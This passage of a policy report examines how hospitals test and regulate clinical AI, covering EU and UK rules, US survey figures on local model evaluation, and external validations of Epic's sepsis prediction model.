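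Adapting a general model does not normally make the hospital responsible for the model itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, whoever modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. No hospital will use close to that much, so OpenAI or Google would remain the provider of the model, and the hospital would become the provider of the system built on it.

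Suppose a hospital's cardiology department wants a general model to read referral letters from family doctors and sort them into urgent, soon and routine. Staff write a prompt, add some past letters as examples and connect the model to the booking system. The tool is probably a medical device, because it judges urgency from symptoms and test results, and doctors will use that judgement to decide who is seen first. If it only sent each letter to the right clinic, it would be administrative software. A patient with unstable angina could die if the tool marked their letter routine, so the hospital could hardly argue for a risk class below IIb, and class III is possible.

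The hospital would then be the manufacturer under device law. It would also be the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, because a notified body must assess devices of that class. It would need a quality system, a technical file, clinical evidence and a pass mark set in advance.

The testing alone would be demanding. If 5% of letters are urgent, the hospital would need about 6,000 old letters to get 300 urgent ones. Even if the tool caught all 300, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Cardiologists would have to agree on the right category for each letter, and someone would have to repeat the test when the model changed.

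The hospital would also need information from the company whose product it adapted. The Act obliges the original provider of a repurposed system to cooperate, unless it has clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. A general chatbot's terms of use could easily include such an exclusion. The developer would still have to provide the basic documentation on the model.

A hospital that buys a certified triage product and uses it as instructed would remain a deployer. It could become the provider if it used the product for children when the vendor had certified it only for adults. Its role is less clear if a registrar pastes referral letters into a general chatbot and asks which are urgent, because it is hard to say whether one employee's habit changes the chatbot's intended purpose.

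### Tools a hospital makes for its own use

The Medical Device Regulation gives hospitals a way to avoid most of the manufacturer's duties. A hospital can make and use its own device without a notified body if it meets these conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity, and does not make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality system.
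- It justifies in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets the needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the design, intended purpose and performance data in enough detail for the national authority to check that the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- It publishes a declaration that the device meets those requirements, with reasons for any exceptions.
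- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The cardiology department might qualify today, but the third condition will become harder to meet as vendors bring certified referral tools to market. The ban on transfers also means that a neighbouring hospital under separate ownership could not take over a working tool and would have to make and test its own.

The AI Act has no matching exemption for hospitals. But an in-house device does not need a notified body's assessment, so on a plain reading it does not meet the second condition for a high-risk product. A hospital that made its own tool for routine referrals could therefore have fewer duties under the AI Act than one that bought a certified product, and nobody outside the hospital would check the tool unless the national authority asked for the file. A tool for emergency triage would still be high-risk under Annex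 III.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the listed safety laws. The 2028 date applies to medical devices and is a year later than originally planned.

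| Date | What applies to hospital AI |
|---|---|
| Now | All of the Medical Device Regulation; the AI Act's bans on certain practices; model developers' duties; the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI devices that need a notified body |

An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both dates, so a careful vendor would work to the earlier one. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the European Parliament's amendments by the Portuguese institute IPN, notes that Annex III may include some medical devices.

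A vendor that has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can also keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This rule is easy to apply to an algorithm with fixed versions, but for a product built on a general model, the vendor and the regulator will have to work out whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. The vendor has a good reason to argue that it does not.

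The device industry had wanted medical devices moved from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, as well as a delay. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU writes its requirements into the product law instead. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move the product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, to Section B. The final agreement of 7 May moved machinery but not medical devices. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complains that industrial AI won its exemption after sustained pressure from Germany.

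This question may be reopened, although Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* treats it as settled. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the European Commission can still ease requirements for particular sectors through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission also proposed the move to Section B in a separate revision of the device regulations in December 2025, and the Omnibus left that proposal undecided. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, concerns compensation rather than testing.

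### What Britain's regulator learned from its sandbox

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, in which companies test real products under its supervision to find out where its rules do not fit. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a pilot that ran from May 2024 to March 2025. The agency received 40 applications and accepted five companies, four of which finished.

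The pilot used expert workshops, virtual tests and hospital tests. In the hospital tests, the AI worked alongside doctors on real, anonymised patient data, but nobody used its outputs to make decisions about patients.

AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The software uses retrieval-augmented generation: it finds relevant passages in a trusted source, and a language model answers from them. Over 436 medical questions it produced no invented content, compared with 23 cases from a baseline model. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Guidelines are also tidier than patients' records, so the result is weak evidence of how well a tool would summarise a chart full of contradictory notes.

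Philips worked on a tool for radiology reports, using 4,000 synthetic reports written by a language model. Using a second language model to evaluate them looked promising, but the MHRA warned of circularity, since the second model may share the errors and biases of the model it evaluates. Hospitals without enough clinicians to grade outputs will be tempted to do the same. A third company, OncoFlow, tried ways of explaining its cancer software's recommendations, and found that the people consulted wanted clearer direction from the regulator on what to explain and to whom.

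The fourth product, FAMOS from Newton's Tree, monitors other AI tools in use. In a pilot, it followed 180 reports at two hospitals and detected over-reliance on the AI at one. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and clinicians' level of experience contributed. Two sites are too few to show how common the problem is.

The pilot also showed that responsibilities overlap. A manufacturer can treat invented text as a matter for its performance claims, but once that text enters a patient's record, it also falls under regulation 17 of the Health and Social Care Act rules, which covers the accuracy of records. A hospital could therefore breach the regulation because of an error rate that the manufacturer had disclosed and considered acceptable.

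Phase 2 ran until March 2026 with seven technologies, including clinical note-taking. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the agency advised on the questions and methods, but the companies carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves.

### Ambient scribes in the NHS

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on when ambient scribes count as medical devices. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that under this guidance a product is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of these products to consider for themselves what they need to deploy them safely.

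The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) fears that this leaves responsibility with individual clinicians and trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals). It also objects that regulators could treat two similar products differently because of how their makers market them. This objection is strong and applies to any regulatory system based on intended purpose. TORTUS, a scribe built on a language model, took part in Phase 2 of the Airlock as a self-declared class I device, while a rival that described its product more modestly might not have to register.

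Suppliers also face mixed signals. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* notes that a company generally needs to be registered as a device maker to join the NHS's registry of scribe suppliers. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the MHRA's view that many scribes are not devices.

NHS England first issued its own guidance on scribes in April 2025, and relies on two clinical-safety standards that apply whether or not a product is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the supplier and DCB0160 the hospital. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

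If a note could omit a patient's allergy, the supplier would record the hazard, rate its likelihood and severity, and describe a safeguard, such as asking the doctor to confirm allergies before signing. The hospital would start from the supplier's safety case and add what the supplier cannot know, such as noisy bays, local abbreviations or a clinic where doctors have four minutes per patient. It would then have to decide whether to use the system.

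DCB0160 requires English hospitals to assess the safety of a documentation tool before using it, a general duty that neither American nor EU law places on hospitals. It does not set a maximum error rate or require a silent trial, so a conscientious hospital might check 300 notes against recordings, while another might spend an afternoon adapting the supplier's paperwork.

### The national commission's recommendations

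The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October.

HTN reports that the commission wants a "shared-responsibility model" with distinct duties for manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals should set out which risk controls each side will run, so that frontline staff are not left with all the work after deployment. Health departments should develop a readiness toolbox that hospitals can use to check whether they can deploy a particular product safely. The commission also found that many AI products reach the market as self-declared class I devices, and thinks some need more oversight.

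MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares another proposal, staged authorisation, to learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision until there was enough evidence to authorise it more fully. That would move part of the testing from before sale to early use. HTN adds that the commission would look for hospitals that can demonstrate readiness, so large teaching hospitals would presumably do most of this testing for other hospitals.

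These are still plans. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the agency will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and in which class. Phase 3 of the Airlock will test ways of monitoring devices after deployment. Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the full timetable for the 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

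Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, the charity that was the commission's research partner. She welcomed the report but said "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

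## Surveys of how many hospitals test their AI

American law leaves most local testing to the hospital's judgement. Nearly all the national figures on how many hospitals do it come from one survey. Each year, the American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' main trade association, sends hospital chief executives a survey on information technology. The AHA asks them to pass it to whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. The ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software, funds the survey, and ONC staff have co-written most of the analyses discussed here.

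### The federal figures for predictive AI

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses survey responses from 2,547 nonfederal acute care hospitals in 2023 (a 58% response rate) and 2,253 in 2024 (51%). It gives extra weight to the kinds of hospital that rarely reply.

In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their EHR, up from 66% a year earlier. In the survey, these hospitals reported whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models on data from their own hospital or health system, or answered "don't know". They answered separately about accuracy, bias and checks after the model went into use. Bias here means that a model works less well for some groups of patients, for example by raising more false alarms for one race than for another.

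Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had checked at least a few after deployment. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models: 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for checks after deployment.

### Why the published figures differ

The lower numbers in many news reports come from a study that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to a summary from Nong's university, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025), the study covered 2,425 hospitals that answered the 2023 survey, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

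Most of the difference between 61% in one study and 82% in the next comes from how many models a hospital had to test to be counted, so the figures don't show a big improvement within a year. In Chang and colleagues' figures for 2023, 80% of users had tested at least a few models for accuracy, but only 63% had tested all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 73% and 44%. Nong's 61% and 44% therefore almost certainly count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

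Two other papers support this reading. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey separately and got nearly the same results for "all or most". In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) cite the *Health Affairs* study for the share of hospitals that evaluated their models "consistently". Two of these three researchers had worked on the *Health Affairs* study.

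| Analysis | Survey year | Accuracy: all or most models | Bias: all or most models | Accuracy: at least a few | Bias: at least a few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 2023 | 61% (probably) | 44% (probably) | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 2023 | 63% | 45% | – | – |
| Chang and colleagues | 2023 | 63% | 44% | 80% | 73% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | 71% | 57% | – | – |
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | 71% | 57% | 82% | 74% |
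| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | 66% | 53% | – | – |

Counting hospitals that tested only a few models raises the 2023 figure by 17 points for accuracy and 29 points for bias. Moving from 2023 to 2024 adds another 2 points for accuracy and 1 point for bias. Everson and colleagues also included hospitals that ran predictive models only outside the EHR, which probably explains their lower figures for 2024.

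Nong's study therefore does not show that 39% of hospitals never tested for accuracy. Testing does seem to have become somewhat more thorough, because the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But the two surveys did not cover the same set of hospitals, and fewer replied in the second year. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not reply tended to be smaller and more rural, and were less often part of a system. Weighting can correct for those traits, but not for any tendency of hospitals with good testing programmes to reply more often than others.

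### What counts as an evaluation

The questionnaire does not cover what the evaluation consisted of or who carried it out. A hospital could answer yes whether it ran a three-month silent trial or spent an afternoon checking 20 old cases. It could also answer yes if the vendor had run the test on the hospital's data.

The phrase "your hospital or health system" also lets a small rural hospital count a test that its parent system ran in the city. That may be reasonable for a billing tool, but it is not for a sepsis score, because sepsis may be much rarer at the rural hospital.

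In 2024, 15% of users answered "don't know" when asked about testing for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for checks after deployment. Since 82% had tested at least one model for accuracy, only about 3% said they had tested none. The true share of hospitals that had done so could therefore be anywhere from 82% to 97%, even if every other answer was correct. The respondents were supposed to know the most about their hospital's IT. If they don't know whether anyone has tested a tool such as the sepsis alert, the doctors who receive its warnings probably don't know either.

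Huang and colleagues also report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A rise this sharp may partly reflect how hospitals filled in the form, but a hospital that does not know who developed a model cannot ask the developer for test results.

The survey answers do not show whether hospitals test the tools that nobody else has tested. MedTech Dive noted that Nong's study could not show how many of the models were medical devices. A cleared device comes with at least its maker's evidence, but an exempt tool may have none.

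Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to test locally than hospitals using them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong's team suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a scheduling tool that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined. The tool predicted which patients would miss appointments, using traits such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. It double-booked those patients' slots, so if both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. The health system instead offered flexible appointment times, video visits and help with transport.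 Testing only for accuracy would not have found the problem, because the tool could have predicted missed appointments very well and still given some groups of patients shorter visits.

Nong does not think her results point to major clinical risks. In an interview with the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (*Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias*, 2025), she said that hospitals have quality-improvement staff and lawyers focused on clinical safety, and that the FDA has rules for clinical tools. She worries more about billing and scheduling. She seems too confident in the FDA, since many AI scribes and chart-summary tools are exempt from its rules.

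### Hospitals in systems and hospitals on their own

The largest divide is between hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system and independent ones. Chang and colleagues found that 86% of system members used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among hospitals that used it, 76% of system members had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independents. The corresponding shares were 62% and 31% for bias testing, and 62% and 38% for checks after deployment.

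The gap in accuracy testing has grown since 2023, when 66% of hospitals in health systems and 44% of independent hospitals tested their AI for accuracy. The share rose by 10 points among system members and fell by 3 points among independent hospitals, though that drop may be due to chance.

Independent hospitals and system members were about equally likely to use predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy. Combining the two sets of figures puts the share at roughly 22% of all independent hospitals (37% used predictive AI, and 59% of those did not report such testing) and about 21% of system members. The two groups differed mainly in that most independent hospitals had no predictive AI, while most system members had it and reported testing most of it.

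Nong says hospitals with few resources face "two bad choices". They can use tools they cannot validate, or go without them and lose whatever benefit they bring. In 2024 most independent hospitals did not use the tools.

Other comparisons show the same pattern. Half of critical access hospitals, a federal category for very small and mostly remote hospitals, used predictive AI, and 59% of those users had tested most of it for accuracy. Among other hospitals, 80% used it, and 74% of those users had tested most of it. The leading record vendor's customers were more likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI (90% against 50%) and to test it for accuracy (80% against 52%). The vendor may make testing easier, or its customers may be richer.

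For-profit hospitals reported the most testing, with 83% checking for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% after deployment. These figures are so similar that I suspect a few chains gave one answer for all their hospitals. If so, the survey has far fewer independent answers than its 2,253 replies, and one head office's answer could shift the national average.

Nong's study found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins, but also at hospitals that had built their own models, so money is not the whole explanation. The researchers point out that building a model and testing one take similar skills. Her earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres, which are among the best-resourced hospitals in the country, showed that practice varied widely. Some centres had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while others left the decision to a single person. Only four mentioned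 considering fairness between groups of patients.

### Who inside the hospital is accountable

In 2024, the survey asked for the first time who was accountable for evaluating predictive models. Respondents could tick several answers:

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
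| Clinical decision support committee or similar | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

About three quarters of hospitals ticked more than one answer, and 13% ticked all five. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence against faulty models. The comparison is generous, because a bank gives each line a different job, while the survey records only that several people share a responsibility. A hospital where five groups are accountable may get five reviews, or each group may assume another has done the review.

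The question also covers only people inside the hospital or its system, so a hospital that relies entirely on its health record vendor's tests cannot report that. Yet 80% of hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from their health record vendor.

### Generative AI spread before anyone counted the tests

The 2024 survey asked hospitals whether they used generative AI but not whether they tested it, so Everson and colleagues compared hospitals' use of generative AI with how they tested their predictive models. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% used a language model integrated with their EHR, and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year.

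For hospitals that used predictive models, the next table shows how many of the three kinds of evaluation (accuracy, bias and checks after deployment) each had applied to most or all of those models.

| Kinds of evaluation | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
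| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did all three kinds of testing were slower to adopt generative AI than those that did one or two. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for size, ownership, health record vendor and other characteristics. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did one.

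The researchers suggest that these are cautious hospitals that can run the technology but want better evidence first. That is plausible, but the survey included no question about why they were waiting, and hospitals held up by a slow purchasing department would have given the same answers.

The paper also states more broadly that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters. That holds only among hospitals that did some testing, since those that did none were the slowest to adopt. Even so, the groups' sizes imply that about 23% of the hospitals using both predictive and generative AI did none of the three evaluations for most of their predictive models. Probably few of them tested their generative tools thoroughly, which is harder.

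Among hospitals that use Epic's record system, 49% already used generative AI, compared with 16% of those that use Oracle's. Everson and colleagues conclude that adoption may depend more on the record vendor and on money than on whether a hospital can check the tools, and that this makes it more important for vendors to ensure their products are safe. This is one of the better arguments for making vendors responsible for product-level testing, because when a vendor switches on a feature, it reaches hospitals that have never tested anything.

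### The 2025 survey and its missing answers

Richwine and colleagues analysed the next survey, which ran from April to October 2025 and had a 55% response rate. Generative AI had become more common than predictive AI, with 77% of hospitals using generative tools and 69% using predictive ones. Use of generative AI integrated with the EHR nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61%. The researchers describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but it includes tools outside the EHR, which the 2024 figure left out.

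Much of the growth comes from ambient scribes, which 73% of hospitals used. Hospitals also used AI to draft messages to patients (42%) and discharge summaries (34%).

The gap between rich and poor hospitals is narrower for generative AI than for predictive AI. After adjustment for other characteristics, hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI, but only 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Critical access hospitals were significantly behind in using predictive AI but not generative AI. About 12% of all hospitals used generative AI and no predictive AI. These hospitals have no predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, on which to learn local validation, so their first attempt will be on a tool that writes text.

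Hospitals are less likely to build their own generative AI tools than their own predictive ones. Of hospitals using generative AI, 29% had developed at least one tool themselves, compared with 55% of those using predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues think that developing generative tools mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing prompts. Hospitals that built their own predictive models were the most likely to test them, so I expect less local testing of generative tools.

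The paper has no results on evaluation, although the survey included a question about it. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question on what share of its generative tools a hospital has evaluated with its own or its system's data. The national figure would be the most useful single number for this report's question, but it does not seem to be public yet. The AHA sells the data to researchers, so the figure may be published soon.

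The number will need careful reading when it appears. The new question has nearly the same wording as the one for predictive models, but its example of accuracy is the "usefulness of generated text", which is not the same as accuracy. A doctor may find a discharge summary useful because it is short and clear, and not notice that it leaves out an allergy. Checks after deployment may cover "accuracy, bias or impact", so a hospital could answer yes after measuring only how many minutes an AI scribe saves.

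The American Hospital Association's questionnaire for the following year (2026) keeps the question and adds one on the use of agentic AI, meaning tools that complete tasks, such as booking appointments, on their own. It has no separate question on whether hospitals have tested these tools. In both questionnaires, hospitals also report the share of their tools for which they have information about development and testing. Comparing those answers with later ones could show what hospitals lose when the ONC's disclosure rule ends on 28 December.

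### Interviews with 25 executives

For a smaller survey in 2026, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh, and KLAS Research, a health IT research firm, interviewed 25 health system executives. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 23 of them (92%) said they evaluate other companies' AI tools before deployment.

Their methods varied widely. Some organisations ran formal test cases with the vendor and required sign-off, while others ran a small pilot or compared the AI's output with human work, for instance by having a person code the same bills. Some executives said that testing was difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's platform or they could not easily run it on their own data. The Groningen researchers had the same difficulty with Epic's summary tool.

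Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment in which to test such tools. So at least 12 organisations evaluated AI without one, and an executive at any of them could truthfully answer yes to the AHA's question. These organisations may have tested in live use, relied on the vendor's demonstration or done something else, but the percentages don't show which.

With so few interviews, the numbers are very rough. Even if the 25 were a random sample of health systems, the true share with a test environment could be from about 24% to 65%, at 95% confidence. UPMC also has an interest in the subject because it has developed Ahavi, a platform for testing AI models on patient data with identifying details removed. The descriptions of how hospitals test are more useful than the percentages, and a national survey could easily use them as answer options.

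These surveys cover only the United States, and their results are a poor guide to Europe, where hospitals have different owners, vendors and legal duties. In England, researchers could read each hospital's DCB0160 safety case to see what the hospital tested, instead of relying on a chief information officer's memory.

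## Studies of AI tools already in use in hospitals

Surveys can show how many hospitals report testing their AI, but measuring how often the tools are wrong requires comparing their outputs with what happened to real patients. The longest record of such comparisons is for a sepsis score from Epic, which hundreds of US hospitals had switched on before anyone independent of the company published a test of it.

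### How the Epic sepsis model spread

Epic released the model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company had built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The first version was a logistic regression that combined weighted facts about the patient, such as laboratory results and drugs, into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

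Hospitals had reason to switch on Epic's sepsis model because it was already in their record software and Epic did not charge for it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a 2021 STAT investigation, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. The money came from an "honor roll" programme that also rewarded other technical upgrades. Epic responded that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model or their own.

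Fierce Healthcare reported that 170 of Epic's customers were using the model by mid-2021. The model had no FDA clearance at the time. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the FDA first cleared an AI sepsis tool in 2024, and a different company made it.

Epic reported in its own documentation that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The measure covers all possible thresholds, so it does not depend on the score at which a hospital sets its alert.

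### What Michigan found in 2021

The University of Michigan's health system asked Karandeep Singh, one of its doctors, to chair a committee overseeing machine learning. He became curious about how little vendors disclosed about their tools, one of which his hospital was using.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

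Doctors had promptly treated many of the patients the tool missed. The tool flagged 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. This is therefore the most important number for a hospital deciding whether to keep the tool.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that should come before real use. It also said that 6 was a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at 6. The threshold was within the range Epic itself suggested, and a different one would not have changed the AUROC.

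Epic also told Becker's that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina and by 7% at Yale after they adopted the model, and it publicised a study that found patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes (Epic, 2021). The Michigan researchers did not measure deaths, so their findings do not contradict these results. An alert that is often wrong may still make nurses look at patients sooner. But hospitals usually introduce an alert along with training and new routines, which could lower mortality even if the model is inaccurate.

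### Why the vendor's figure was so much higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh questions how Epic defined sepsis, not its calculations. He explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The company had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

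A later study at the same hospital measured how much this mattered. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analysed 77,582 stays and calculated the AUROC three times, changing only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
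| Scores before doctors had also ordered any test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 |

Epic's model performed slightly worse than chance before doctors suspected anything. Much of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own orders, which were inputs to its score. A hospital could not have learned this from the AUROC on Epic's information sheet. It would have needed the time of every score and order, and someone would have had to think of comparing them.

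### The predictive value at two hospitals

An alert's positive predictive value falls where sepsis is rarer, and the Michigan figures show by how much. The formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × sepsis rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × sepsis rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − sepsis rate)]

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the Michigan study's sensitivity as 33%, specificity as 83% and sepsis rate as 6.6%. The calculation below applies these figures to 10,000 hospital stays.

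| | Michigan's sepsis rate (6.6%) | Half that rate (3.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 660 | 330 |
| Correct alerts (33% of these) | 218 | 109 |
| Stays without sepsis | 9,340 | 9,670 |
| False alerts (17% of these) | 1,588 | 1,644 |
| Positive predictive value | 218 ÷ 1,806 = 12% | 109 ÷ 1,753 = 6% |
| Patients to check per sepsis case | 8 | 16 |

When the sepsis rate halves, correct alerts halve too but false alerts barely change, so staff have to check about twice as many patients for each case they find. Healthcare Innovation's report on the Michigan study gave 15 patients checked per case found, but the study's own counts (843 correct alerts out of 6,971) give about 8.

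Sensitivity and specificity vary between hospitals, but the calculation assumes they are constant. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. According to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, at a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis, to 0.72, at two hospitals where 4% to 5% did.

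A model may therefore be more accurate at a hospital where sepsis is less common, and still a larger share of its alarms there may be false. The better accuracy may instead outweigh the lower rate of sepsis, so the hospital has to measure how many of its alarms are false.

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside validations of Epic's predictive tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The combined AUROC was 0.65 for Epic's first sepsis model. It was 0.76 for a score that predicts whether a patient is near the end of life, while Epic's own figures for that score averaged 0.89. Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a patient may need intensive care or die, had a combined AUROC of 0.79, almost exactly what the company had reported. A buyer therefore cannot correct Epic's figures by lowering them all by the same amount. Even the deterioration index's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 between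 groups of patients.

### A better model, and the hospitals that kept the old one

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, used a clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital train the model on its own records.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model before switching it on. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

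| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, and Epic's internal estimate of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right this time. The researchers got that estimate from two Epic employees in a Microsoft Teams meeting, so other hospitals could not easily look it up.

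The thresholds are more worrying than the AUROCs. Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37. Part of the gap exists because local training gives each hospital a slightly different model, but that only strengthens the case for choosing the threshold locally, since a vendor cannot supply one that works everywhere.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, but 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan began under those conditions. The researchers excluded those patients, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

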